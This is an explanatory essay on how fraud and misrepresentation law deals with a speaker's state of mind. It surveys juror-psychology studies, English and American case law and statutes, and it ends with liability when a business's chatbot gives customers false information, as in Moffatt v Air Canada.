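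- His uncle pays him $100 to take a duffel bag across the border. His sister doubts that it is a birthday present, and his uncle winks and says "it's just coffee".
- His uncle gives him a gift-wrapped package for a friend and says it is a birthday present.
- His uncle breaks into the car while John is asleep and hides the drugs.

The researchers intended these versions to suggest knowledge, recklessness, negligence and blamelessness, respectively. The second resembles Jewell's case, and the third resembles the example in Judge Kennedy's dissent of a child with a gift-wrapped package.

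In the first experiment, 118 people read one version of each story and picked John's mental state from a list of definitions. The table shows the percentage who chose each answer, averaged over the nine offences.

| Evidence in the story | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's own conduct shows that he knows | 81 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Strong grounds for suspicion | 28 | 40 | 30 | 2 |
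| Weak grounds for suspicion | 8 | 28 | 53 | 11 |
| John took precautions and had no warning | 3 | 4 | 20 | 74 |

People did well when the evidence was clear. The 40 per cent in the second row shows how little they agreed about strong suspicion, so three jurors who heard about the same wink and the same $100 could easily reach three different conclusions. It is not an accuracy score, because the researchers accepted that "knowing" and "negligent" were also plausible readings.

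The third row is more worrying for defendants. The researchers wrote those stories so that John should have been suspicious but wasn't, yet 36 per cent of participants thought he knew the fact or was aware of the risk. Only 11 per cent erred the other way and called him blameless. When the researchers told participants outright in a later version that the possibility had not occurred to John, the share who thought he was aware fell only to 21 per cent.

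### Deciding guilt before deciding knowledge

The other experiments asked whether John was guilty. When the offence mentioned no mental state and the story described John's thoughts, 82 per cent of participants convicted him if he thought there was a good chance that the incriminating fact existed, and 88 per cent if he knew it did. Fewer than half convicted him if he had not considered the possibility. Most participants apparently thought suspicion was enough for guilt.

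The researchers then gave 103 new participants an offence that required John to act "knowingly", with the word in bold and a definition underneath. This made almost no difference. Of those who read that John only thought there was a good chance, 81 per cent still convicted him.

A final experiment with 94 people added a question about John's mental state after the question about guilt. Among participants who had read that the offence required knowledge, 33 per cent said that John knew when he only suspected, compared with 18 per cent of an earlier group who had classified him without hearing about any legal consequences. Ginther and colleagues suggest that people who already think a defendant deserves conviction tend to find the mental state that the law requires, probably without realising it.

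That explains only some of the convictions. Only 33 per cent of people in the final experiment thought John knew. If they convicted as often as people in the previous experiment, about 81 per cent found him guilty, so at least 48 per cent convicted him of a knowing offence without believing that he acted knowingly. They may have ignored the instruction on purpose or failed to take it in, and the experiment doesn't show which.

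Real jurors might do better than the participants, who worked alone, read one paragraph about each case and received no instruction about the burden of proof. The researchers expected that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would have noticeably changed the results. But participants always learned that the drugs were in the car or that the claim was false, and people who know how things turned out tend to think the outcome was more predictable than it was. Jurors in a fraud case are in a similar position, because they hear all the evidence that a statement was false before they decide whether it seemed false to the speaker.

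### How the available answers change the verdict

In *The Misjudgment of Criminal Responsibility* (Beattey and Fondacaro, 2017), mock jurors often chose purpose, the most blameworthy mental state, for defendants who legal experts thought were at most reckless or negligent. Beattey and Fondacaro had predicted this because people generally assume that others control what they do. The experts had no access to a real defendant's mind either, so the study measures how far jurors disagree with legal experts, which may differ from how often jurors are wrong.

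A juror's answer also depends on which other answers the judge mentions. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026) adapted the facts of a Massachusetts case in which a man fleeing the police in a stolen car drove down the wrong side of a highway and killed another driver. In the experiments on knowledge, participants were told that he was guilty of second-degree murder only if he caused the death knowingly. Most also read a legal definition of "knowingly", which required him to be aware that the death was practically certain.

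In the first experiment, with 202 people, 73 per cent said that the driver acted knowingly when the only alternative was "not knowingly". When they could choose "recklessly" instead, only 17 per cent said "knowingly". People might have chosen "recklessly" only because it was the better of two acceptable labels. So in the next experiment, with 198 people, one group answered separate yes-or-no questions about knowledge and recklessness and could say yes to both. In that group, 34 per cent said he acted knowingly, compared with 58 per cent of those who answered only the question about knowledge. The gap was similar in a third experiment, whether or not participants received the legal definitions.

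Mott and Solomon tested whether people had said "knowingly" only because they wanted some way to express blame. They described recklessness to one group but gave them no chance to call the driver reckless. Across two runs with 536 people in total, 46 per cent of this group said he acted knowingly, compared with 59 per cent of those who had not heard about recklessness. The effect was smaller but did not disappear, which suggests that hearing the word "recklessly" makes people understand "knowingly" more narrowly.

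These differences could change verdicts. If six jurors voted independently and had to be unanimous, they would find that the person knew about 4 per cent of the time at the 58 per cent rate, and about 0.15 per cent of the time at the 34 per cent rate. Real jurors discuss the case, so the actual effect on verdicts could be larger or smaller.

### Judging honesty from demeanour

Judges and jurors can also watch a defendant testify. Stirling J. did this in *Derry v Peek* and believed the directors, although he had reason to be suspicious of most of them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47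 per cent of lies.

An observer's impression that someone is lying is weak evidence. Observers correctly identified 47 per cent of lies, but they also mistook 39 per cent of true statements for lies. Under the method used earlier to combine evidence, the likelihood ratio is 47/39, or about 1.2, compared with 6 for the surveyor's email in the invented example. If a court thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a witness is lying, an average observer's impression that he is lying should raise that figure only to about 55 per cent.

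Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, as an honest defendant in a fraud trial has good reason to. In a 2011 review, *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond concluded that observers are bad at detecting lies mainly because liars behave much like people telling the truth. If so, teaching judges to look for different signs would not help much.

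Courts usually have more to go on than the participants in these studies, who seldom had documents to check or a chance to cross-examine. But demeanour is also weak evidence of what someone once believed, because at best it shows whether a witness is lying now. A director who has persuaded himself over the years that he always believed the prospectus may look honest when he says so.

### Brain scans

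In *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (2020), Jones criticizes the criminal justice system for simply assuming that most jurors can reliably distinguish knowledge from recklessness. In *Predicting the Knowledge–Recklessness Distinction in the Human Brain* (2017), Vilares, Jones and colleagues looked for this difference by scanning the brains of 40 people while they decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. Sometimes participants knew that the suitcase contained contraband, and sometimes they knew only that it might. A machine-learning program used the scans to predict with high accuracy which situation a person was in. Its accuracy depended on how large the risks were and how much participants knew about them.

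The result suggests that the legal distinction corresponds to a real difference between people at the moment of decision, even if jurors struggle to see it from outside. But it does not provide a way to find out what a defendant knew. The researchers controlled what each participant knew, so they could train the program on scans with known answers, and they scanned participants during the decision. A court has no scan of a seller from when he quoted a floor area. A scan at the time of the trial would record him remembering the sale or preparing to defend himself, and he can't return to the state he was in when he spoke. An AI developer may have an easier task, since it can often run a saved model again on the same question.

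### Applying the results to fraud

People have trouble telling knowledge from recklessness, but this matters less in an ordinary fraud claim than in a drug case. Either state of mind is enough for fraud under *Derry v Peek*, so a juror who confuses them still reaches the right verdict.

In a fraud claim, the more important distinction is between a speaker who was aware that he might be wrong and one who was merely careless. The seller who counted a stairwell twice was careless. When the evidence gave weak grounds for suspicion, more than a third of participants in *Decoding Guilty Minds* misjudged John on a similar distinction. If jurors judge sellers the same way, they will find some careless ones liable for fraud. This prediction is reasonable, but the experiments do not test it directly. Insurance fraud was only one of the nine offences, and Ginther and colleagues did not interpret the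 results for individual offences because they had not designed the study to compare them.

The legal tests also differ. John is reckless under the Model Penal Code if he thinks there is a good chance that his bag contains drugs, but a seller with similar doubts about his figure might still believe it on balance, which would probably be a defence under *Derry*. Jurors applying section 526 of the Restatement must compare the seller's confidence with the confidence his words implied, which no participant in these experiments was asked to do.

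In their last experiment, Mott and Solomon found that people were less likely to say "recklessly" when the instructions also mentioned negligence. This effect probably applies to fraud. A judge who tells jurors that a careless speaker may be liable for negligence, but not for fraud, may therefore make them less likely to call carelessness fraud. The jury in *Taylor v Ashton* drew the same distinction.

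The percentages themselves should not be applied to deceit claims. They come from American volunteers who read short stories, mostly about physical harm, drugs and other crimes that did not involve a false statement. English judges usually try deceit claims without a jury and give written reasons that an appeal court can examine. The law professors' higher scores suggest that legal training helps people apply the definitions, but the professors were sorting stories that described John's thoughts. They did not have to infer from emails and trading positions whether a LIBOR submitter thought that 4.295 per cent was wrong or just as good an answer as 4.29.

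## Choosing liability that does not depend on belief

Judges and jurors who are unsure what speakers knew will let some liars go and condemn some honest people. In an invented example, 1,000 speakers have each made a false statement to one listener, and 100 of them lied. A court finds 60 per cent of the liars liable for fraud, but also 5 per cent of the speakers who made honest errors. That is 60 liars and 45 honest speakers, so 43 per cent of the 105 people held liable did not lie. The other 40 liars escape liability, and 895 listeners recover nothing.

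The findings become less reliable when lies are rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 speakers had lied, the same court would catch 12 liars and condemn 49 honest speakers.

These mistakes come from using a belief-based standard, under which a court asks whether the speaker believed the statement. Under a truth-based standard, a false statement is enough for liability. The court would hold all 1,000 speakers liable and could not be wrong about their beliefs, but 900 of them would be honest, and some would have taken every possible care. Under a reasonable-care standard, the court asks whether the speaker took as much care to be accurate as a competent speaker would have. English and American lawmakers use all three standards, usually with a different remedy for each.

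### Reasonable care and its limits

Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, quoted in the South Carolina Bar's *Negligent Misrepresentation* (2021), contains an American version of the reasonable-care standard. Like the duty in *Florenzano*, it covers people who give others false information for use in business, either as part of their work or when they have a financial stake. They must pay for losses from justifiable reliance on the information if they did not use "reasonable care or competence" in obtaining or communicating it.

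Sincerity is no defence under section 552, but speakers are not responsible for facts they had no way of knowing. In *Cummings v. HPG*, building owners sued a company over its PVC roofs, some of which proved prone to shattering. The company had made its statements about the roofs no later than 1986, and by 1990 it had recorded 121 shattered roofs. The court rejected both the fraud and negligence claims because the owners had no evidence that the company could have known in 1986 that its statements were false.

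A careless statement can reach many more people than the speaker had in mind, so courts also restrict who can sue. *Negligent Misrepresentation in Missouri* (Schnurbusch, 1985) describes two New York decisions by Judge Cardozo that shaped this restriction. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans used a public weigher, who knew that the buyer would pay according to his certificate. The weigher carelessly overstated the weight by 11,854 pounds. Cardozo held him liable to the buyer because the certificate's whole purpose was to guide the buyer.

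In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly certified the balance sheet of an insolvent company, and a lender relied on it. Cardozo held that the accountants could be liable to the lender for fraud, but not for negligence. He feared that a "thoughtless slip or blunder" would otherwise expose them to claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people.

Section 552 falls between these two decisions. A careless speaker is liable only to a limited group whom he means to guide or knows his client means to guide, and only for the kind of transaction he had in mind or a substantially similar one. A fraudulent speaker is liable to anyone whose reliance he had reason to expect. People who give casual answers usually owe no duty of care. Prosser (1966), in *Misrepresentation and Third Persons*, cites a case in which a bystander asked the weight of a tombstone had only to answer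 honestly.

English judges were slower than Parliament to accept liability for carelessness. After *Derry v Peek* they generally refused damages for careless statements that caused only financial loss, except in relationships of trust such as between solicitor and client. The House of Lords abandoned that position in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), more than 70 years after Parliament had accepted such liability for company prospectuses.

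### The Directors Liability Act 1890

In 1890, the year after *Derry*, an MP named Warmington asked the House of Commons to change the law for people who issue prospectuses. He complained that someone who had published a false statement could now escape liability by saying that he had done nothing to check it and that nobody could prove fraud. The Attorney General agreed that "the recent case in the House of Lords" had probably made some amendment necessary (Hansard, 18 March 1890).

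Under the resulting Act, a director had to compensate investors for an untrue statement in a prospectus unless he proved that he had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true, and did believe it, until the company allotted the shares. Parliament kept this rule in section 84 of the *Companies (Consolidation) Act 1908*.

Belief still mattered under the Act, but the director had to prove and justify it. If a court couldn't tell whether he had believed the prospectus, he lost, whereas under *Derry* the investor would have lost. Sir Henry Peek might still have lost his case under the Act, because Lord Herschell thought that reasonable men could have believed what the tramway directors said about steam.

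When the Lords debated the Bill in August, three of the judges who had decided for those directors disagreed about how far it should go (Hansard, 5 August 1890). Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, accepted that a director should have to justify his own statements. But the Bill also required directors who quoted an expert, such as an engineer or valuer, to prove that they had reasonable ground to think the expert was competent and sincere. Halsbury wanted to remove this requirement.

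Herschell replied that without it, promoters would have reason to hire incompetent experts willing to write favourable reports. Lord Bramwell agreed. He imagined a promoter who consults half a dozen respectable experts without getting the report he wants, then finds one who will write it for the fee. On the other side, Lord Morris predicted that juries would treat any false report as proof that the director had no good reason to trust its author, so directors would hire only famous engineers and young ones would never find work.

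As a compromise, the 1908 Act required a director who quoted an expert to prove only that the quotation was fair, but an investor could still win by proving that the director had no reasonable ground to think the expert competent.

Lord Selborne pointed out that a director who had become mentally ill since issuing the prospectus could not prove what he had once believed, however honest he had been. Any reversed burden of proof has this problem. Herschell doubted that reversing the burden mattered much in practice because, in his experience, the director always had to explain himself once an investor had shown that a statement was untrue.

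### The barges in *Howard Marine*

Section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967* extended the approach of the 1890 Act to contracts generally. If one party's false statement leads the other into a contract that causes a loss, the speaker must pay damages as if he had been fraudulent. He avoids liability if he proves that he had reasonable ground to believe the statement and still believed it when the contract was made.

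The Court of Appeal's decision in *Howard Marine and Dredging Co. Ltd v A. Ogden & Sons* (1977) shows how hard this can be to prove. Ogdens had won a contract to excavate the site of a sewage works on Tyneside and needed two barges to dump the clay at sea. In July 1974 they asked Mr O'Loughlin, the marine manager at Howards, who owned the barges, how much each barge could carry. He said about 1,600 tonnes, subject to weather, fuel load and time of year.

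The true figure was about 1,055 tonnes. Ogdens had based their costs on carrying 600 cubic metres of clay per trip, a load that weighed 1,200 tonnes and would have left the deck awash. They discovered the true capacity in March 1975, after months of work, and refused to pay any more hire. Howards sued for £93,183, and Ogdens counterclaimed for £600,000.

O'Loughlin had looked the barges up in Lloyd's Register, a standard directory of ships. It gave their deadweight, the total weight of cargo, fuel and stores a ship can carry, as 1,800 tonnes. He remembered that number and subtracted an allowance for fuel and other items. But the Register, which was rarely wrong, was wrong about these barges. Their German documents, in Howards' London office, gave a figure of 1,055 tonnes, and O'Loughlin had seen it.

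All the judges accepted that O'Loughlin was honest, so Ogdens could not have won in deceit. Lord Denning thought he also had reasonable ground for his belief, because people in shipping regarded Lloyd's Register as the Bible. Lord Justice Bridge studied the transcript and disagreed. The trial judge had thought O'Loughlin never took in the German figure, but O'Loughlin had testified that he saw it and rejected it because it was for fresh water and because he was more interested in the barges' volume than in the weight they could carry. He knew that fresh water made a difference of 30 tonnes at most, and neither reason explained why he preferred the Register to the ship's own documents. Lord Justice Shaw agreed with Bridge, so Howards lost by two votes to one.

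The burden of proof affected Bridge's decision. He doubted that O'Loughlin owed Ogdens a duty of care under the ordinary law of negligence or that, if he did, the evidence established a breach. On the same evidence, he held Howards liable under the Act because they could not prove that O'Loughlin had reasonable ground for his belief. Herschell's view that the burden makes little difference may be right when a speaker has a good explanation, which O'Loughlin lacked.

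Speakers who lose under section 2(1) can also face heavy damages. An annotation published by PacLII, an online library of Pacific Islands law, cites *Royscott Trust v Rogerson* (1991), in which the Court of Appeal applied the same measure of damages as for fraud. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 5 in essence*, a summary for law students, calls this the "fiction of fraud" and notes that the speaker can't reduce the damages by arguing that a loss was too remote. An honest but careless seller may therefore owe as much as one who lied. The House of Lords later declined to say whether *Royscott* was right.

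### Falsity alone: from rescission to damages

Rescission is the oldest remedy that does not depend on the speaker's belief. An innocent seller loses the bargain but does not have to pay for the buyer's other losses. Because even this can be harsh when the error was small, section 2(2) of the 1967 Act allows a court to uphold the contract and award damages instead, after comparing the harm each course would do. The court has no such power if the seller was fraudulent.

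Some American courts went further and awarded damages against innocent speakers. Prosser traces the practice to a judge who seemed "serenely ignorant" that damages and rescission were different remedies, though later courts adopted it deliberately. By 1966 he counted about eighteen jurisdictions that allowed such claims. These jurisdictions generally limited the claims to sales and rentals of property, and to speakers who stood to gain financially.

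Section 552C of the Restatement (Second) adopted the rule for sales, rentals and exchanges. In *Hoffman v. Connall* (1987), the Washington Supreme Court considered how far the rule extends. A couple had bought five acres near Spokane to keep horses. The seller had shown his broker where the boundaries ran, and the broker repeated this to the buyers. A survey later showed that the fence and parts of the corral, cattle run and horse shed stood 18 to 21 feet inside the neighbour's land. Moving them would cost almost $6,000.

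An intermediate court had held both the owner and the broker liable, although neither had any reason to suspect a mistake, and the owner did not appeal. The Supreme Court said that owners are liable for innocent errors about boundaries because courts presume that they know their own land. It refused to extend this rule to brokers, who need only take reasonable care. It also noted that the buyers could have bought title insurance that required a survey. Justice Dore, dissenting, thought the broker was in a far better position than the buyers to check the boundaries. The owner had claimed that there was an earlier survey, and a search of public records would have shown that there was none.

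Under section 552C, an innocent seller pays only the difference between what the buyer gave and what he received. Suppose a buyer pays $1,000,000 for a building after the seller overstates its floor area, and spends $20,000 on equipment that doesn't fit. The building is worth $900,000, but it would have been worth $1,050,000 if the stated area had been right. (The figures are invented.) Under the Restatement's rules, the buyer could recover:

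- $170,000 for fraud, made up of the $150,000 shortfall from the promised value and the wasted $20,000
- $120,000 for negligence, made up of the $100,000 overpayment and the wasted $20,000
- $100,000 for an innocent misrepresentation, which covers only the overpayment.

The economic harm volume of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement has a section on negligent misrepresentation but none on innocent misrepresentation. Courts that have adopted section 552C can still apply it. Elsewhere, the buyer may have to rely on rescission or on a warranty in the contract.

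### Prospectuses and advertisements

Congress adopted a truth-based standard for share offerings in section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the provision at issue in *Omnicare*. A company is liable if its registration statement contains a materially false statement of fact, however honest and careful its officers were. Directors and underwriters, the banks that help sell the shares, have a defence similar to the one in the 1890 Act. They must prove they investigated reasonably and had reasonable ground to believe the statement. If they relied on an expert for it, they need not have investigated, but must prove they had no reasonable ground to think it false.

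Investors usually don't have to show that they read the document, but they must show that their shares were sold under it, which can be impossible once those shares have mixed with others on the market. Damages cannot exceed the public offering price, and a defendant can reduce them by proving that the shares fell for a reason other than the misstatement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, also acts against false claims without proving that anyone lied. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. The agency considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and would matter to their choices. According to *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (Gergen, 2018), the FTC looks at whether an advertisement deceives, or would deceive, a significant portion of its audience. The agency also expects advertisers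 to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so an advertiser without evidence can break the law even if nobody proves the claim false.

The basic sanction is an order to stop making the claim, and consumers can't use the Act to sue for damages. To win civil penalties from a company that broke an FTC rule, the agency must prove that the company knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly implied such knowledge. So the speaker's state of mind matters again when the sanction is more severe.

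### Two routes in one statute

The Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, a model statute that many American states have adopted, lets creditors choose between proving a debtor's state of mind and proving financial facts. The Act concerns debtors who give property away or sell it for too little, not false statements, but a debtor's purpose is as hard to observe as a speaker's belief.

Suppose a man owes $200,000 and has $60,000 in savings and a cottage worth $120,000. He sells the cottage to his sister for $20,000. A creditor can challenge the sale by proving that the man meant to "hinder, delay, or defraud" his creditors. The Act lists eleven signs that a court may consider, including whether the buyer was a relative, whether the debtor hid the sale or kept control of the property, and whether someone had recently sued him. An honest debtor may show several of these signs, just as an honest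 speaker may have received a report that contradicted what he said.

The creditor can also undo the sale without proving the man's purpose, even if the man only wanted to help his sister. The creditor must instead prove that the man did not receive reasonably equivalent value for the cottage and was insolvent at the time or became so as a result. The man received a sixth of what the cottage was worth, and he was already insolvent before the sale because he had $180,000 to meet debts of $200,000.

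If the man had $1 million in savings, he would not be insolvent, and the creditor would probably have to prove his intent. Only those who were already creditors at the time of the transfer can use the insolvency route. Existing and later creditors alike can sue over a transfer the debtor intended as a fraud. Under either route, the main remedy is to make the property or its value available to pay the debt. A sister who bought in good faith would get credit for the $20,000 she paid.

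In 2014, the uniform law's drafters removed "fraudulent" from its title, partly because liability based on insolvency has nothing to do with fraud.

### When each standard makes sense

A truth-based standard is easiest to defend when the speaker can check the facts with much less effort than the listener. An owner usually knows more about his land than a buyer, and a company knows more about its accounts than an investor. *Hoffman* was a harder case because the broker and the buyers could all have looked for a survey.

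The cost of checking matters too. Suppose, using invented figures, that O'Loughlin could have consulted the German documents for £20, and that relying on memory created a 5 per cent risk of a £50,000 loss. Checking would have avoided an average loss of £2,500, so he ought to have done it. Both a reasonable-care standard and a truth-based one would have given him a reason to check.

Now suppose a seller has already hired a competent surveyor, and a second survey would cost $3,000 but reduce the expected loss from errors by only $1,000. Even a seller who has to pay for every error would not buy the second survey. In this case a truth-based standard makes the seller, rather than the buyer, pay for the remaining errors, but it does not make the statement more accurate. The court also does not have to decide how many surveys are enough, which is useful if judges are bad at assessing the speaker's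 work.

Severe sanctions are a reason to keep a belief-based standard. In the opening example, the court catches 60 per cent of liars. If a lie earns $1,000 and the penalty is $1,000, a liar still gains $400 on average. To remove that profit, the court would have to raise the penalty to about $1,667, which the 45 honest speakers it wrongly condemns would also have to pay. Prison or professional disgrace would harm them more. When penalties are this severe, it makes sense to require strong proof of a guilty mind, even though more liars will escape. A seller who only has to return an overpayment has less reason to object if the court doesn't examine his beliefs.

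A truth-based standard also requires a truth that a court can establish later. Surveyors can measure a boundary, and an engineer can calculate what a barge will carry. But on a day when nobody was lending, there may be no true rate against which a court could check a LIBOR submission.

### Does a weaker mental element mean a narrower claim?

These rules suggest that when a claim doesn't require proof of a guilty state of mind, lawmakers usually reduce what claimants can recover or limit who can sue.

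| Rule | Role of the speaker's state of mind | Who can claim | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud under the Restatement | Claimant proves scienter | Anyone whose reliance the speaker intended or had reason to expect | All losses, often including the lost bargain, and sometimes punitive damages |
| Section 552 | Honest belief does not excuse carelessness | A limited group the speaker meant or knew he would guide | Actual losses, but not the lost bargain |
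| Section 552C | None | The other party to a sale, rental or exchange | The overpayment |
| Section 2(1) of the 1967 Act | Speaker proves a reasonable belief | The other party to the contract | Damages as for fraud |
| Section 11, against the company | None | Investors who can trace their shares to the offering | The fall in value, up to the offering price |
| FTC Act | None for an order to stop | The FTC | An order to stop, with further proof for penalties |

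Prosser attributes the pattern to courts' alarm at the prospect of financial losses "vastly disproportionate to the defendant's fault". A liar has little ground to object to paying for all the harm he caused, but an accountant who makes one careless mistake may not deserve to be bankrupted by strangers' claims.

Section 2(1) of the 1967 Act is the clearest exception, because an honest speaker pays the same damages as a fraudulent one, though it fits part of the pattern in that only the other party to the contract can sue. Another exception is *Johnson v. Healy*, a Connecticut case about a new house on unstable ground. The builder had told the buyer that there was "nothing wrong" with the house, and he had no notice of the problem. According to the Casebriefs study aid on the case, the court held him liable for the difference between the value of the house as he had described it and its actual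 value. That is the measure used for fraud in the building example, not the smaller one in section 552C. The court treated the builder's statement much like a warranty, in which a seller promises that a fact is true regardless of what he believes.

Section 11 only partly fits the pattern. The tracing requirement and the limit on damages narrow liability, but investors usually don't have to prove reliance, and an innocent company can owe enormous damages after a large offering.

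### Silence and hedging

A speaker who is liable for every false statement can protect himself by saying less. The court in *Hoffman* mentioned the concern that a strictly liable broker might give buyers less information, since any additional fact could turn out to be wrong.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a broker can save each buyer $300 by telling them where a boundary runs. He is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and each error costs the buyer $6,000, so errors cost an average of $120 per answer. Buyers therefore gain an average of $180 from his answer. But if he is strictly liable and earns nothing extra for answering, each answer costs him $120 on average, and he will probably stay silent. Under a reasonable-care standard, he can answer without paying for errors that care would not have prevented.

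Speakers can also hedge. "The boundary may be near the fence" is less likely to be false than "the boundary is the fence", but it is less useful to someone building a corral. A company can add "we believe" to a factual claim, which makes the claim harder to challenge under *Omnicare*. When careful speakers are vague, their statements become harder to distinguish from those of people who know very little.

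Some speakers try to avoid liability by contract. In *Howard Marine*, the hire terms made Ogdens' acceptance of the barges "conclusive evidence" that they were fit for the work. Denning thought the clause was fair between two commercial firms and would have enforced it. Bridge held that it did not cover the barges' capacity, which an ordinary inspection could not reveal. He also saw no reason to overturn the trial judge's view that relying on the clause would be unfair. If courts enforced such clauses freely, Parliament's stricter standard would apply mainly to speakers whose contracts lacked one.

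Lawmakers can reduce the problem of silence by requiring people to speak. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, and section 11 makes it liable for misleading omissions as well as false statements. A broker has no similar duty to volunteer his opinion about a fence. A truth-based standard is therefore more likely to deprive listeners of useful information when speaking is voluntary.

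### What a strict scienter rule costs

The main objection to a strict scienter rule, which Warmington made in 1890, is that people lose money because of statements nobody bothered to check, while the speakers keep what they gained. In the opening example, 895 of 1,000 listeners recover nothing. A speaker who expects courts to excuse honest mistakes also has less reason to look for bad news, unless he becomes suspicious enough for wilful blindness to apply.

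Scienter rules can also prevent people misled by a proven liar from recovering. Gergen describes a 1928 Michigan case, *Greenville National Bank v. National Hardwood*, in which a company's officers published false financial information to sell its bonds. Other investors relied on the same information to buy the company's stock. The court held that the stock buyers could not recover because the officers had meant to deceive only the bond buyers. At that time, a claimant had to prove both that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the speaker intended the claimant to act on it in the way the claimant did.

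American lawmakers relaxed the second requirement, so that a fraudster also became liable to people whose reliance he merely had reason to expect. Gergen thinks this was a mistake, even though he accepts that *Greenville* was unjust. Once courts stopped asking whether the speaker had intended the victim to rely on him, they began asking whether that reliance was reasonable. A liar could then escape liability by arguing that a sensible person would not have believed him.

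Under the older rule, a gullible victim could recover. In *Hyma v. Lee* (1953), a history professor said a spiritualist had tricked him into believing she could speak to the dead. She told him the spirits recommended keeping stock in a failing paint company, drilling for oil on his land and sending cash to a stranger who claimed to be in a Mexican prison. The trial judge dismissed his claim because he was an intelligent man who had acted "with his eyes open". The Michigan Supreme Court reinstated it, and he eventually won $4,000. Gergen believes a court would almost certainly dismiss the same claim today. He reports that most of the suits accusing low-ranked American law schools of publishing misleading employment statistics were dismissed in the same way, before the graduates who brought them could obtain evidence of what the schools intended.

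Gergen would have courts restore the requirement of intended reliance and stop dismissing claims because the victim was foolish. Since he would make claimants prove more about the speaker's purpose, his argument does not support replacing scienter with a truth-based standard. But the history he describes fits the pattern in the table. When courts made one part of the speaker's state of mind easier to prove, they ended up narrowing the claim elsewhere, and the people who lost their claims were often those easiest to deceive.

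## Deciding whose knowledge counts when an AI system makes a false statement

Even rules that ignore belief assume that some person or company made the statement. When a chatbot composes an answer, the customer may be the first person to see it. Suppose a shop allows refunds for 30 days, but the chatbot on its website tells a café owner that she has 90. She buys a £400 coffee grinder for her business and tries to return it on day 60, but the shop refuses. The shop's manager knows the true policy but has never seen the chatbot's answer.

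The announcement that overstated a company's sales raised a similar problem. If a court combines the manager's knowledge with the chatbot's words, the shop told a customer something it knew was false. If the court instead requires that one individual both made the statement and knew it was false, there was no fraud, because the manager didn't make the statement and the chatbot isn't legally an individual.

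### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a Legal Statement on harm that people unintentionally cause through AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published it in July 2026. The statement does not bind any court, but Whittaker (2026), a member of the expert group that advised the drafters, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

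Under English law an AI system has no legal personality, so it can't be sued, and nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. A claimant therefore has to show that a person or company is responsible for the false statement. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) describes several ways to do this. A company may have held the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, represented that the chatbot's answers are correct, or adopted a particular answer as its own.

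The shop probably did the first of these by putting the chatbot on its website. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that the drafters think a court would usually treat such a chatbot's statements as the business's own. But someone who merely passes on an answer as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. No English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf.

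Once a court has attributed the answer to the shop, it must still decide whether the shop was at fault. For negligence, the drafters would look more at careless decisions in designing, testing and deploying the chatbot than at the answer itself. For deceit, a developer or user must have "intended that the AI should produce the false output" or been reckless about whether it was true. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes this test and adds that the person must have intended someone to believe the output.

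It is not obvious what recklessness means here. Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 refund questions a month, and the shop knows from testing that 1 per cent of the answers are wrong. The manager can be almost certain that the chatbot will mislead about 100 customers next month, but she doesn't know which ones. She hasn't seen the individual answers, so she has no belief in any of them, right or wrong. On a very literal reading of *Derry v Peek*, she might therefore be liable for every false one. But Lord Herschell was describing people who don't care whether they tell the truth, and a manager who tests the chatbot and fixes its errors does care.

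The answer changes if the tests show that the chatbot overstates the refund period in 60 per cent of conversations, and the manager leaves it running because the mistake helps to sell grinders. She still doesn't know who will receive a false answer or how it will be worded, but she knows roughly what its content will be. She seems to have what Slaughter and May's account of the legal test calls "sufficient knowledge of the representation's parameters".

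The café owner might have an easier claim under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which requires the speaker to prove that he reasonably believed the statement. The shop could not prove this, since its manager believed the refund period was 30 days. If the chatbot's answer counts as the shop's statement, the section could make the shop liable however thoroughly it had tested the chatbot. Parliament wrote the defence for speakers who believed what they said, as O'Loughlin did in *Howard Marine*, and it may not help a company whose staff knew the truth but didn't know what its chatbot was saying.

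### The airline's chatbot: *Moffatt v Air Canada*

British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, decided a case much like the café owner's in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page where the airline said that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund within the 90 days. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay.

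Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

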